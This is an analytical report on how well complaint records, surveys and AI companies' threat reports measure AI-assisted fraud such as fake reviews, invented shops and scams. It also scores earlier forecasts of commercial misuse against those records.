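American agencies would find it hard to agree on a common label for AI-related complaints. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2025 that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can't determine a total number of scam complaints because of limitations in their data, partly due to how they collect complaints. None of the 13 agencies that GAO spoke to knew of a government-wide strategy against scams. GAO recommended that the FBI lead the work on one, and the bureau has since outlined steps towards it. Such a strategy could include a shared definition of an AI-related complaint,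 with separate labels for scams carried out with AI and scams that use AI as bait. For now, IC3's records are the only ones of these that give the share of complaints labelled as AI-related.

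## How much misuse do the records miss?

The records probably miss most misuse. In American surveys, only about one fraud victim in twenty complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau (a private body that takes complaints about companies), and many victims can't tell whether the fraudster used AI. Depending on how many victims don't report the fraud or don't recognise the AI, the FBI's 22,364 AI-labelled complaints could represent a couple of hundred thousand incidents or several million. Nobody has measured how often victims recognise AI, and for some kinds of misuse, such as AI-made refund claims, there is too little evidence to make any estimate.

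### Two rates and one kind of error

A fraud enters the record as an AI incident only if the victim reports it and somebody recognises the AI. Some other incidents get the label by mistake. So:

recorded AI incidents = (true AI incidents × reporting rate × recognition rate) + incidents wrongly labelled as AI

The recognition rate is the share of reported AI incidents that carry the label. Rearranging gives the correction:

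true AI incidents = (recorded AI incidents − incidents wrongly labelled as AI) / (reporting rate × recognition rate)

The table applies this to the FBI's total for 2025. The rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Reporting rate | Recognition rate | True incidents if every label is right | True incidents if half the labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 224,000 | 112,000 |
| 5% | 50% | 895,000 | 447,000 |
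| 20% | 10% | 1.1 million | 559,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 4.5 million | 2.2 million |

If every label is correct, the highest estimate is twenty times the lowest, because the two reporting rates differ by a factor of four and the two recognition rates by a factor of five. Wrong labels affect the estimate less than these rates do, unless nearly all the labels are wrong.

Estimating the share of fraud that involves AI, rather than the number of incidents, requires only one of the rates if victims of AI fraud report as often as other victims. The reporting rate then cancels out, which leaves the correction already worked through for investment complaints. But victims of AI fraud may report more often, because people who lose more are more likely to report it. The FBI's AI-labelled complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints.

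### Who complains

The main American evidence comes from three surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found that about 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. Most of them complained to the seller or manufacturer (30%) or to a bank, card company or other payment service (12%). Under 3% complained to any government body, and under 1% to a state or federal one. Just over 2% complained to a Better Business Bureau.

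For small frauds, then, the table's 5% reporting rate is a high estimate of the share reported to a federal body like the FBI. At 1% reporting and 10% recognition, the 22,364 complaints would imply about 22 million incidents.

The complaint rate also depends on the type of fraud. About 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but under 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. Complaints are therefore a poor way to count supplement adverts that use cloned doctors.

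Survey answers depend on victims remembering what they did. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) avoided this problem by matching complaints in the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database to the customer records of nine companies that had faced legal action.

| Case | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Case B" (name withheld) | 12.3 million | $40 to $90 | 0.35 |
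| Ideal, payday loan applications | 2.0 million | $30 to $40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure, dietary supplements | 681,000 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer, computer security | 304,000 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum, payday loan applications | 70,000 | $110 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy, business opportunity | 11,400 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
| Guidance, business coaching | 6,700 | $1,600 to $8,000 | 28.8 |
| PHLG, money transfers for impostor scams | 2,600 | $500 | 109.4 |
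| MoneyNow, business opportunity | 1,800 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

The highest complaint rate is about 400 times the lowest. Larger losses clearly go with more complaints, but Raval's case selection exaggerates the pattern. He needed at least 150 complaints per company for his statistics, so a scheme with 1,800 victims could qualify only if at least 8% of them had complained. A small scheme with twenty complaints would not have qualified, and small schemes most resemble everyday commercial misuse.

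Reporting also varies between communities. Raval estimated that the number of complaints per victim falls by 61% as the black share of an area's population goes from 0% to 100%, and by 43% as the Hispanic share does. The gap appeared whether victims had lost tens of dollars or thousands, so he thought lower social trust was a better explanation than people not knowing where to complain. Complaint rates in heavily black areas were only slightly higher than elsewhere, but after he corrected for the difference in reporting, the implied rate of victimisation was more than three times as high. A map of AI complaints would probably understate victimisation in these areas too.

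These rates allow a rough estimate for Australia's ghost stores, the invented local shops that drew more than 700 complaints in 2025. If 3% of customers complained to a government body, the shops had about 23,000 customers. If they complained as rarely as SimplePure's customers did, the shops had about 740,000. With about 150 known shops, that is between 150 and 4,900 customers per shop, and neither number is absurd. But the rates come from older American frauds, and many ghost-store customers receive their goods and never realise that the local shop was invented.

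### How the FTC gets from $12.7 billion to $196 billion

The FTC uses Raval's results in its yearly report to Congress on older consumers. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) divides the losses that people of all ages reported in 2024 into three bands and scales each one up using an assumed reporting rate.

| Loss per person | Reported | Scaled up, high estimate | Scaled up, low estimate |
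|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (6.7% reported) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion (6.7% reported) | $11.8 billion (100% reported) |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two totals differ only because FTC staff make different assumptions about how often people who lost $10,000 or more report it. For the high estimate, staff assume that these people report as rarely as those who lost a few thousand, although none of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. For the low estimate, they assume that all of them report, which can't be true. The FTC calls the low estimate very conservative.

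The 2.0% and 6.7% reporting rates rest on few cases. They equal the simple averages of Raval's six cases with average losses under $1,000 and his three cases above it. PHLG, where nearly 11% of victims complained, accounts for most of the 2.0%. The other five cases average 0.26%, and using that rate would raise the estimate of small losses from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion and even the low total to about $84 billion. Other flaws have the opposite effect. Within each band, people who lost more probably report more often, so Sentinel captures a larger share of the money than of the victims, and scaling up by the share of victims makes the estimate too high.

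For people over 60, the same method gave an estimate of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024. The next year's report, published in October 2026, gives an upper estimate of $119.5 billion for 2025. Press accounts differ on the lower estimate, which is $13.5 billion in Novak (2026), *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, and $13.3 billion in Rijo (2026), *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*. Novak also notes that the FTC gives no data on scams that use AI, so nobody can apply the method to them directly. If the FTC's two assumptions about large losses held for the FBI's $893 million of AI-labelled losses, the true total would be between about $0.9 billion and $13 billion, not counting scams in which victims didn't notice the AI.

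The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates in *The Scam Economy* (2026) that online scams and crimes cost $119 billion or more in 2024, compared with the $16.6 billion that people reported to the FBI. The similarity to the FTC's $119.5 billion is a coincidence, since the FTC's figure covers only people over 60 and a different year.

The United States does not seem close to having an official total. GAO recommended working towards a government-wide estimate and a common definition of scams, but the FBI disagreed with both.

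### What Britain's Crime Survey adds

A household survey doesn't depend on victims complaining, because interviewers ask a sample of the population whether anything happened to them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used the Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate that there were 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026. In the same period, Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly from the public, equal to 7.8% of that estimate. For the year to March 2025, the ONS estimated 4.2 million incidents, and the service's predecessor, Action Fraud, recorded 299,046, or 7.1%.

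The ratio is a crude reporting rate, because the survey includes a lot of fraud that few people would take to the police. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, it covers things like scam emails. Of the 4.2 million incidents, 1.2 million involved no loss, and in another 2.1 million the victim got all the money back. Someone whose bank has already refunded them has little reason to report the fraud to the police as well. The UK government's *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud* supports this, finding that victims most often told their bank and that under 10% told the police or Action Fraud.

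The survey also helps estimate how often people report large losses to the FTC. Among British incidents with a loss, 1% cost the victim £10,000 or more. Among Americans who reported a loss to Sentinel, 13% had lost $10,000 or more. If fraud is broadly alike in the two countries, people with very large losses are roughly ten times as likely to report as everyone else. Ten times the FTC's 2.0% reporting rate is 20%, and using that rate in the bottom band gives a total of just under $80 billion. This is a rough calculation from two countries and a rounded 1%, but a 20% reporting rate is more believable than either 6.7% or 100%.

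The survey is a much better guide to trends than the records. Its estimate of fraud rose 11% in the year to June 2026. Direct reports to Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, rose 15%, and the ONS attributes some of the increase in recorded fraud to improvements in the reporting system. Reports from the banking body UK Finance rose 79%, to about a million, mainly because it worked more closely with its members. The ONS left recorded fraud out of its bulletin for the year to December 2025 but still published the survey estimates.

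The Crime Survey still misses much of the misuse described here. Interviewers speak only to people in private households, so the survey excludes a shop that refunds a customer because of an AI-generated crack in a photo of a vase. The Home Office surveys businesses separately and found that 27% of those with employees had experienced fraud in a year, but the most common kind was fake invoices. People also can't report fraud they don't know about, so a woman who bought a bad kettle because of fifty fake reviews won't mention it if she believes the reviews were real.

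### How a few answers can inflate a survey

Surveys can also produce figures that are far too high. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two Microsoft researchers, explained why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If a survey asks 1,000 people about their losses and the answers are scaled up to 200 million adults, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds $10 billion to the national total, even if he misremembered, exaggerated or typed an extra zero. Nobody can claim a loss below zero, so the errors don't cancel out.

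This warning applies well to fraud losses because a few people lose most of the money. Among older Americans who reported a loss in 2025, the 6% who had lost more than $100,000 accounted for 70% of the total. A sample of 1,000 people might include none of them, making its estimate much too low, or two of them, making it much too high.

Yes-or-no questions can also overstate how common a rare event is. If one adult in 1,000 lost money to an AI-made scam last year, and 1% of everyone else wrongly says yes, the survey will show about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. Such mistakes seem likely with AI, since a victim who has read about voice cloning may wrongly believe that an ordinary scam call used it. The Crime Survey is less prone to these problems because its headline figure counts incidents rather than adding up money, and because fraud in general is common.

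The FTC's high estimate has the same problem, though it doesn't come from a survey. Staff multiply large reported losses by about fifteen, so one false claim of $10 million would add about $150 million to the estimate.

### Estimating a total from two lists

There is a way to estimate a hidden total without asking anyone. Biologists net some fish, mark them, put them back and net again. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was about a tenth of the fish in the lake. The method is called capture–recapture, and it works with any two lists of the same kind of thing:

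total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both lists

Suppose a consumer regulator knows of 1,000 fake shops, a card company knows of 500, and 50 shops are on both lists. The regulator knows of a tenth of the shops on the card company's list. If it also knows of a tenth of all fake shops, there are 10,000 in total.

That last step requires the lists to be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a shop's chance of being on the other. If the card company copied 250 of its 500 shops from the regulator and found the rest itself, the overlap would be those 250 plus 25 others, and the formula would give about 1,800 shops instead of the true 10,000. If the lists were independent but shops changed their names so often that staff recognised only 10 of the 50 matches, the formula would give 50,000.

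Fraud records overlap too much, which makes an estimate based on that overlap too low. The FTC's database takes in some of the FBI's complaints, and Report Fraud receives referrals from UK Finance and from Cifas, a fraud-prevention body. Even without this copying, a victim determined enough to write to the FBI will probably write to the FTC too. The AI companies' lists can't be matched with the others because they have no names or numbers in common. OpenAI has records of accounts and prompts, while the police have records of victims and bank transfers.

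Online shops look like the best candidates for this kind of estimate, because each has a web address that every organization can see and use to identify it. Australia's regulator, Shopify and a card company could compare their lists of ghost stores, drop every entry that one of them had passed to another, and get a usable estimate of how many stores they all missed. The estimate would still be somewhat low, because the clumsiest shops would turn up on every list.

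### What AI companies see

AI companies see the fraudster's instructions, so they know AI was used, which victims often don't. But they have difficulty telling whether a request is fraudulent. Most of the schemes they have described are scams run through conversation.

OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes accounts, probably in Cambodia, that wrote and translated messages offering high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts. The languages included Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The FTC calls this a task scam. People believe they are earning commission until the app requires a deposit before they can withdraw any money. Such scams contributed to a rise of nearly 300% in older Americans' reported losses to fake jobs in 2024. The other networks OpenAI has banned, including the fake dating agency in Indonesia, also drew people into conversations.

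Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported two similar schemes in 2025. In one, a fraudster used Claude to polish his clumsy English so that his fake job offers to people in Eastern Europe would sound professional. In the other, a bot on the messaging service Telegram wrote replies for romance scammers. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month, and its operators advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence.

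Google's threat researchers focused on government-backed hackers and propaganda in their January 2025 report on misuse of its Gemini model. Google's evidence on petty commercial deception comes from its advertising and Maps teams.

In nearly all of these schemes, the model wrote or translated text, which a person who knew the language could have done instead. None of the cases involves a seller of fake reviews. A request for fifty positive reviews of a garlic press could come from a fraudster, a student or a web designer who needs filler, and one small account gives an investigator little evidence to follow. The best record of fake-review writing from a toolmaker is still Rytr's usage logs, which became public because the FTC sued.

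These reports cover selected cases, so counting them won't produce a rate of misuse. In October 2025 OpenAI, whose service had hundreds of millions of users, said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A company's investigators write up what is new, what they can link to a group and what other companies can use. Fraudsters who run a downloadable model on their own computers never appear in these reports, because no company sees their prompts.

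One statement OpenAI published in October 2025 comes closer to a rate. OpenAI said people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimated that this was up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. If "millions" means at least two million, people were using ChatGPT for scams at least about 670,000 times a month. One scammer could account for hundreds of those uses, so the figure doesn't show how many scammers or victims there were. It does suggest that the 22,364 complaints in a year represent only a small part of the misuse.

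### The estimates side by side

The ranges below are judgements based on the samples, removal counts and complaints in earlier sections and the reporting rates in this one. A true figure could fall outside its range. The FBI range uses the illustrative rates in the first table, with the lower end reduced to allow for wrong labels. "None" in the last column means that the evidence doesn't support a range.

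| Form of misuse | Recorded figure | Plausible range | Main source of doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, whoever wrote them | Trustpilot removed 7.8 million in 2025 | 5% to 15% of published reviews | The best-documented sample predates chatbots | Low |
| AI-written reviews, honest or fake | Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected ones in 2025 | 1% to 4% of prominent Amazon reviews; 3% to 30% of reviews of professional services | Detector companies chose most of the samples | Moderate for Amazon, low for services |
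| AI-written fake reviews | No platform count | 0% to 3% of reviews of services in late 2024, possibly more since | The text doesn't show whether the customer was real | Low |
| Invented shops | More than 700 complaints about some 150 shops in Australia in 2025 | 20,000 to 700,000 customers in Australia | American reporting rates; unknown share using AI | Very low |
| Fraudulent plays of AI music | Up to 85% of plays of AI tracks on Deezer in 2025 | 0.9% to 2.6% of all plays on Deezer | Deezer alone judges which tracks are AI and which plays are fraudulent | Moderate |
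| Online crime in which AI was a tool | 22,364 complaints to the FBI in 2025 | 100,000 to 4.5 million incidents | Nobody has measured how often victims recognise AI | Very low |
| Adverts with cloned endorsers | Google suspended more than 700,000 advertiser accounts in 2024 | Cannot be estimated | The count covers accounts, not adverts or victims, and not all used AI | None |
| Mass-produced books | No regular count; a detector flagged 82% of 558 new herbal titles | Cannot be estimated | One category, and many titles may have no readers | None |
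| AI-made refund claims | No count | Cannot be estimated | Merchants can't reliably check the images | None |

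## How have earlier forecasts of commercial misuse fared?

Forecasters have been good at naming what people would do with generative AI. OpenAI warned in 2019 about machine-written spam and online impersonation, and both happened. Forecasts of the amount of misuse have done worse, mostly because the records can't confirm or refute them. The consultancy Deloitte projected that American fraud losses could reach $40 billion by 2027, and reported losses were close to the projected path in 2025. But the projection starts from all reported internet crime, so losses could reach that level even if AI contributed little. AI seems mainly to have replaced human writers of fake reviews, but it has added a large number of new music tracks.

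A forecast of kind predicts what people will do, a forecast of amount predicts how much they will do it, and a forecast of effect predicts the consequences, such as people losing trust in what they read. Scoring a forecast requires a resolution criterion, the published figure or event that decides whether the forecast was right. Few of these forecasters stated one, so a scorer has to infer it, and a stricter scorer could rate several of the forecasts lower.

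### What people would do

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years. Their scenarios were illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts", but some of their statements are specific enough to check. They wrote that attackers might no longer need to know their targets' language. In 2025, OpenAI described scam networks that were using ChatGPT to write in Swahili and Haitian Creole. Brundage and colleagues also thought chatbots might eventually "masquerade visually as another person in a video chat". In January 2024, according to Deloitte, an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer and fake colleagues.

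Other ideas in the same report have no match in the records. One was that criminals would choose victims by using AI to estimate their wealth and willingness to pay. A victim wouldn't know how the fraudster had picked her, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that this isn't happening. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem, noting that successful attacks may be "difficult to attribute to AI versus human labor or simple automation", which closely describes the bots in the TruHeight case.

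OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. The company held back the full version over fears of misuse. It listed four malicious uses, including impersonating people online and using the model to "automate the production of spam/phishing content". (Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money.) OpenAI also said it could train the model further on Amazon reviews and then generate new ones by star rating and product category. It presented this as an example of how to control the model's output and did not include fake reviews in its list of malicious uses.

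OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages over nine months and watched for abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that people on public forums had discussed using the model for spam and phishing but had not written any code to do so. They concluded that the danger from less skilled attackers was "not as immediate as we previously thought". They worried more about a future product, because "easy-to-use interfaces can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors", but found it hard to say when that would happen.

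Rytr began selling its "Testimonial & Review" setting in April 2021, about seventeen months after Solaiman and colleagues published their forecast. Its customers needed only enough skill to fill in a form. Solaiman and colleagues were right that a simple interface would make misuse easier, but their monitoring would probably have missed Rytr's users. They followed forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, which a removal firm that wants reviews has no reason to visit.

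Solaiman and colleagues also cited an experiment in which researchers had trained the smallest GPT-2 to write convincing fake Yelp and Amazon reviews. The technique therefore existed in 2019, well before the first official warnings. On 30 June 2023 the FTC said that generative AI "is likely to make it easier for bad actors to write fake reviews". The CMA published *AI Foundation Models* (2023) on 18 September. According to Lewis Silkin's *CMA publishes initial report on AI foundation models* (2023), the CMA thought the models would probably make fake reviews cheaper and easier to create.

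Both regulators were right, but they deserve little credit as forecasters because one Rytr subscriber was already generating thousands of handbag reviews in December 2022, six months before the FTC's statement.

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, first published in October 2023, predicted that by 2025 generative AI would be "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". This forecast could more easily have been wrong, but it has held up well for everyday commercial misuse. Michael Smith planned his streaming fraud in 2017, before he had any AI songs, and sellers were buying reviews and inventing local businesses long before ChatGPT.

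### How much, and with what effect

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to raise the rate at which fraudsters could attack and to make carefully targeted messages more common relative to generic ones. The FBI's complaint counts allow a rough test of this. Phishing complaints fell from 342,494 in 2021 to 298,878 in 2023 and 191,561 in 2025. Over the same four years, complaints of business email compromise, which usually takes more preparation, rose from 19,954 to 24,768, or from about six to thirteen for every hundred phishing complaints.

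The two counts seem to support the prediction about targeting and weaken the one about volume, but both conclusions are uncertain. People may have stopped reporting junk email to the FBI, and neither count records whether AI wrote the messages.

The UK government's paper rated it "highly likely", meaning 80% to 90% on its probability scale, that criminals' use of generative AI would "accelerate the frequency and sophistication of scams". The forecast covered about eighteen months, to roughly April 2025. According to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), complaints to the FBI fell slightly in 2024, from about 880,000 to nearly 860,000, while losses increased by a third. Complaints then rose 17% in 2025. Whether the prediction held depends on the year and on whether "frequency" means complaints or money, and neither figure isolates the effect of AI.

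The same paper gave the same probability to criminals adopting generative AI "at the same rate and pace as the general population". Fake reviews and consumer complaints allow a rough comparison. In late 2024, at most 23% of the fake reviews that the Transparency Company identified were wholly or partly AI-written (3.2 out of 14). AI text made up about 16% of consumers' complaints to the American financial regulator that summer. These figures fit equal adoption, but they also fit much slower adoption by fraudsters, since the 23% is a ceiling.

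Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, wrote in January 2024 that AI "will almost certainly increase the volume and heighten the impact of cyber attacks" within two years. The forecast was about hacking, so it is useful here mainly as a comparison. American complaints about the five crime types that the FBI classes as cyber threats, including ransomware and data breaches, rose 15% between 2023 and 2025, from 8,826 to 10,153. Reported losses fell 22%, from $666 million to $518 million. On this evidence, the volume rose but the impact didn't, although the FBI's ransomware losses usually exclude lost business, and American complaints are an imperfect test of a British forecast.

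Warnings can also become stronger as people repeat them. *Fake It Until You Pay for It*, a post by the law firm Proskauer, said the FTC feared AI "could lead to a drastic increase in the prevalence of fake reviews". A claim that AI makes fake reviews easier to write had become a forecast that there would be many more of them, without saying how many. Testing that forecast would require repeated samples of published reviews.

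Forecasts about the effects of misuse are the hardest to check. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the public "will need to become more skeptical of text they find online". This is partly advice, and if it is read as a prediction that people would become more sceptical, none of the four kinds of enforcement record can confirm it. Trustpilot received 15% more reviews in 2025 than in 2024, so people are still writing them, but the increase doesn't show whether readers believe them.

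### Deloitte's $40 billion

Deloitte wrote that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" a year in America by 2027, with losses growing 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023. Kim (2024) reported the projection on 7 June 2024 in *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts*.

In a one-paragraph explanation of its method, Deloitte says its staff gave each of the FBI's 26 crime types a "generative AI fraud risk" score, then assigned each type growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. It drew on historical trends and the judgement of its fraud specialists.

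The starting figure almost certainly covers all reported internet crime. Losses for the 26 crime types in the FBI's 2023 tables add up to $12.35 billion, including ransomware, property scams and lottery fraud, whether or not anybody used AI. The $40 billion is therefore a projection of all such losses in a world where fraudsters have AI, not only of the losses caused by AI.

A smaller problem is that the 32% growth rate doesn't quite produce the $40 billion forecast. Four years at that rate turns $12.3 billion into $37.3 billion, and reaching $40 billion takes about 34%, so Deloitte probably rounded up.

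| Year | Deloitte's path at 32% a year | Total losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | No count |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion | No count |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28.3 billion | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | Not yet published | Not yet published |

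Halfway through its forecast period, Deloitte's projection looks very accurate, but it may still prove too high. Losses grew 26% in 2025 and would now have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* puts the conservative scenario at about $22 billion, which would require growth of under 3% a year.

Extrapolating from past losses, without considering generative AI, could have produced a forecast close to Deloitte's $40 billion for 2027. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or 44% a year, and most of that growth came before ChatGPT. Continued growth at 44% would bring losses above $50 billion in 2027, while growth at 2023's rate of 21% would bring them to $27 billion. Deloitte's forecast falls between the two, so losses of $40 billion would not be evidence that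 AI caused the increase.

Losses by type of fraud also count against an AI explanation. Deloitte singled out business email compromise as a fraud that AI would let criminals commit at scale, and estimated that losses from it could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in its aggressive scenario. Those losses were $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach that figure. Investment fraud, by contrast, accounts for about half of the $8.4 billion rise in total losses since 2023. Fraudsters do use AI in investment schemes, but only 7.3% of investment fraud losses are in complaints that mention it.

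Deloitte's $40 billion can't be checked against the $893 million of AI-labelled losses, because the two figures measure different things. Deloitte's total includes every reported dollar, whether or not AI was involved, while the AI label records only that a complaint mentioned AI. One figure could stay flat while the other doubled. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* invites the comparison by wrongly saying that the FBI's report "isolates the financial toll" of AI tools. Both figures leave out victims who never complain.

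The same Deloitte centre has since projected that losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion by 2028. The projection is based on 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, so it can't be checked against the FBI's totals, and it is too early to judge its accuracy.

### How the forecasts scored

| Forecast | Type | What would count as right | Verdict |
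|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018: fraudsters won't need to speak the victim's language | Kind | A documented scheme that relies on AI translation | Borne out |
| OpenAI, February 2019: automated spam, phishing and impersonation | Kind | Documented cases | Borne out |
| Solaiman and colleagues, November 2019: easy interfaces will let unskilled people misuse models | Kind | Unskilled users of a ready-made tool | Borne out |
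| FTC and CMA, 2023: fake reviews become easier to write | Kind | Businesses using chatbots to write them | Borne out, but already happening |
| UK government, October 2023: AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | Kind | Most recorded schemes are older than the tools | Borne out |
| Brundage and colleagues: a higher rate of attack | Amount | More attempts per fraudster | Impossible to judge |
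| Proskauer, 2023: a drastic increase in the prevalence of fake reviews | Amount | Repeated samples with a much higher fake share | Impossible to judge |
| UK government: AI makes scams more frequent by 2025 | Amount | More scams, with AI as a cause | Impossible to judge |
| NCSC, January 2024: more cyber attacks, with more impact | Amount | Rises in both by January 2026 | Partly |
| Deloitte, 2024: $40 billion of fraud losses in 2027 | Amount | An FBI total near $40 billion for 2027 | Not yet; near its path in 2025 |
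| Deloitte: $11.5 billion of email fraud by 2027 (aggressive scenario) | Amount | FBI losses for business email compromise | Not yet; far below its path |
| OpenAI, 2019: the public becomes more sceptical of online text | Effect | Repeated surveys of trust | Impossible to judge |

Forecasts of what kinds of misuse would occur did by far the best, but they were also the easiest to get right. One documented case is enough to confirm them, and because most have no deadline, they would be wrong only if the misuse never happened. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* predicted that people were more likely to misuse text generators if the output became "more reliable and coherent", and it is hard to imagine that being false.

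### More misuse, or the same misuse with fewer writers?

Brundage and colleagues argue that misuse will grow because AI makes it cheaper. If AI does work that used to need a skilled person, more people can afford to cheat, each of them can cheat more often, and victims who weren't worth the effort become worth it. The rival view, substitution, is that AI mostly replaces paid writers in schemes that would have gone ahead anyway. The cost argument is sound, but how much growth it predicts depends on how much of a scheme's cost was writing.

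As an invented example, suppose a broker charges $4 for a posted review and pays the writer 50 cents of it. If AI makes the text free and the broker passes on the saving, the price falls by 12.5%. If sellers order 2% more reviews for every 1% cut in price, orders rise by 25%, a real increase but far short of doubling. If the writer had been paid $3.50 of the $4, the price would fall by almost 90%, which could transform the trade.

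Actual prices suggest that writing was a small part of the cost of a review. The cheapest reviews Which? found in 2022, before ChatGPT, cost about US$5. The Singapore price in 2026 was still about US$4, although the text had become almost free. The prices come from different countries and platforms, so a modest fall is still possible.

Solaiman and colleagues expected something like this in 2019. They thought that cheaper text "will not in itself be sufficient to enable major use", because platforms relied heavily on signals such as the timing of posts and the links between accounts. Years later, Trustpilot's vice-president of technology said much the same about the company's filters.

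The Transparency Company's sample gives a rough upper limit on how much AI increased fake reviews. If every AI-written review in the sample was fake, and none would have existed without AI, AI raised the fake share from 10.8% to about 14% and the number of fakes by 30%. There was no increase if the AI-written reviews were all honest or all replaced human-written fakes. The upper limit for 2024 alone could be higher, since the sample may include older reviews.

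Other evidence on reviews is mostly consistent with this. Tripadvisor counted 34% fewer attempts to post fake reviews in 2024 than in 2023, and Lerman and colleagues found no abrupt jumps in Trustpilot's total volume over those two years. But Trustpilot told investors in 2026 that fake volume was rising across the industry, and its removals suggest that it was probably right. Substitution seems to have been the larger effect up to 2024, but there is too little evidence from 2025 and 2026 to tell whether that has changed.

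In music, by contrast, recording used to be most of the cost of putting a song on a streaming service, and AI generators removed that cost. On Deezer, AI tracks added to the human ones rather than replacing them, although most fraudulent plays still went to tracks that weren't AI-generated.

It is harder to tell whether generative AI has led to new misuse in scams. Deloitte cites scam software on sale from $20, but fraud compounds that use forced labour already had cheap writers, though those writers often didn't know the victim's language. A network in Cambodia that can now send job offers in Kinyarwanda may be reaching people whom few foreign scammers had written to before, and that would be new misuse even if the number of scammers stayed the same. The FBI's figures can't show this, because few of those victims would complain to an American agency.

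## How should the records be used to forecast misuse?

Next year's enforcement records can be predicted reasonably well, but the predictions reveal little about misuse because the figures also depend on what victims notice, how the record-keeper works and what the law allows. For example, if complaints to the FBI grow as fast as they did in 2025 and the share that mention AI doubles, the bureau's next annual report will label about 52,000 complaints as AI-related. The number would be the same whether fraudsters had doubled their use of AI or victims had become twice as likely to mention it. Repeated random samples are the best way to distinguish between these explanations, but hardly anyone takes them. None of the records supports a forecast of catastrophic misuse.

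### From a record to a question

Forecasting how often incidents will happen is routine in other safety-critical fields. Research on AI incidents is still mostly about finding patterns and causes, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

A forecaster needs a series that its publisher is likely to keep reporting in the same form. The FBI has published complaint totals for 25 years, so its next total is a safe choice to forecast. Amazon's count of blocked reviews would have been a poor one, because in 2025 the company switched from a number to "hundreds of millions", which doesn't show whether the total passed 300 million.

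The forecaster then has to decide how the question will be resolved. Good Judgment Open (2019), a website where volunteers forecast public events, asked how many complaints the FBI would receive that year and said the FBI's 2019 report, expected in spring 2020, would decide the answer. A question about the AI label needs more detail because some AI counts differ between the bureau's tables for 2025. A usable version would be: "How many complaints will the FBI label 'AI Related' in the main table of its report on 2026, if it publishes the report by the end of 2027 and keeps the same definition?"

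The next step is to find a base rate, meaning what usually happens to figures of this kind. The AI label has only one year of data. The FBI prints an asterisk for 2023 and 2024 because it didn't collect the figure in those years, and anyone who reads the asterisks as zeros will see a sharp rise that didn't happen.

Trends in total complaints and in cryptocurrency complaints can help forecast misuse. Total complaints grew by about 5% a year between 2020 and 2025, but fell 2% in 2024 and rose 17% in 2025. The cryptocurrency label is older than the AI label, and complaints from people over 60 that carried it nearly doubled from 16,968 in 2023 to 33,369 in 2024, then grew 27% to 42,271 in 2025. The use of a label can therefore grow quickly one year and much more slowly the next. Even the 27% growth came from an increase in all complaints from older people, since the share involving cryptocurrency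 fell from about 23% to 21%.

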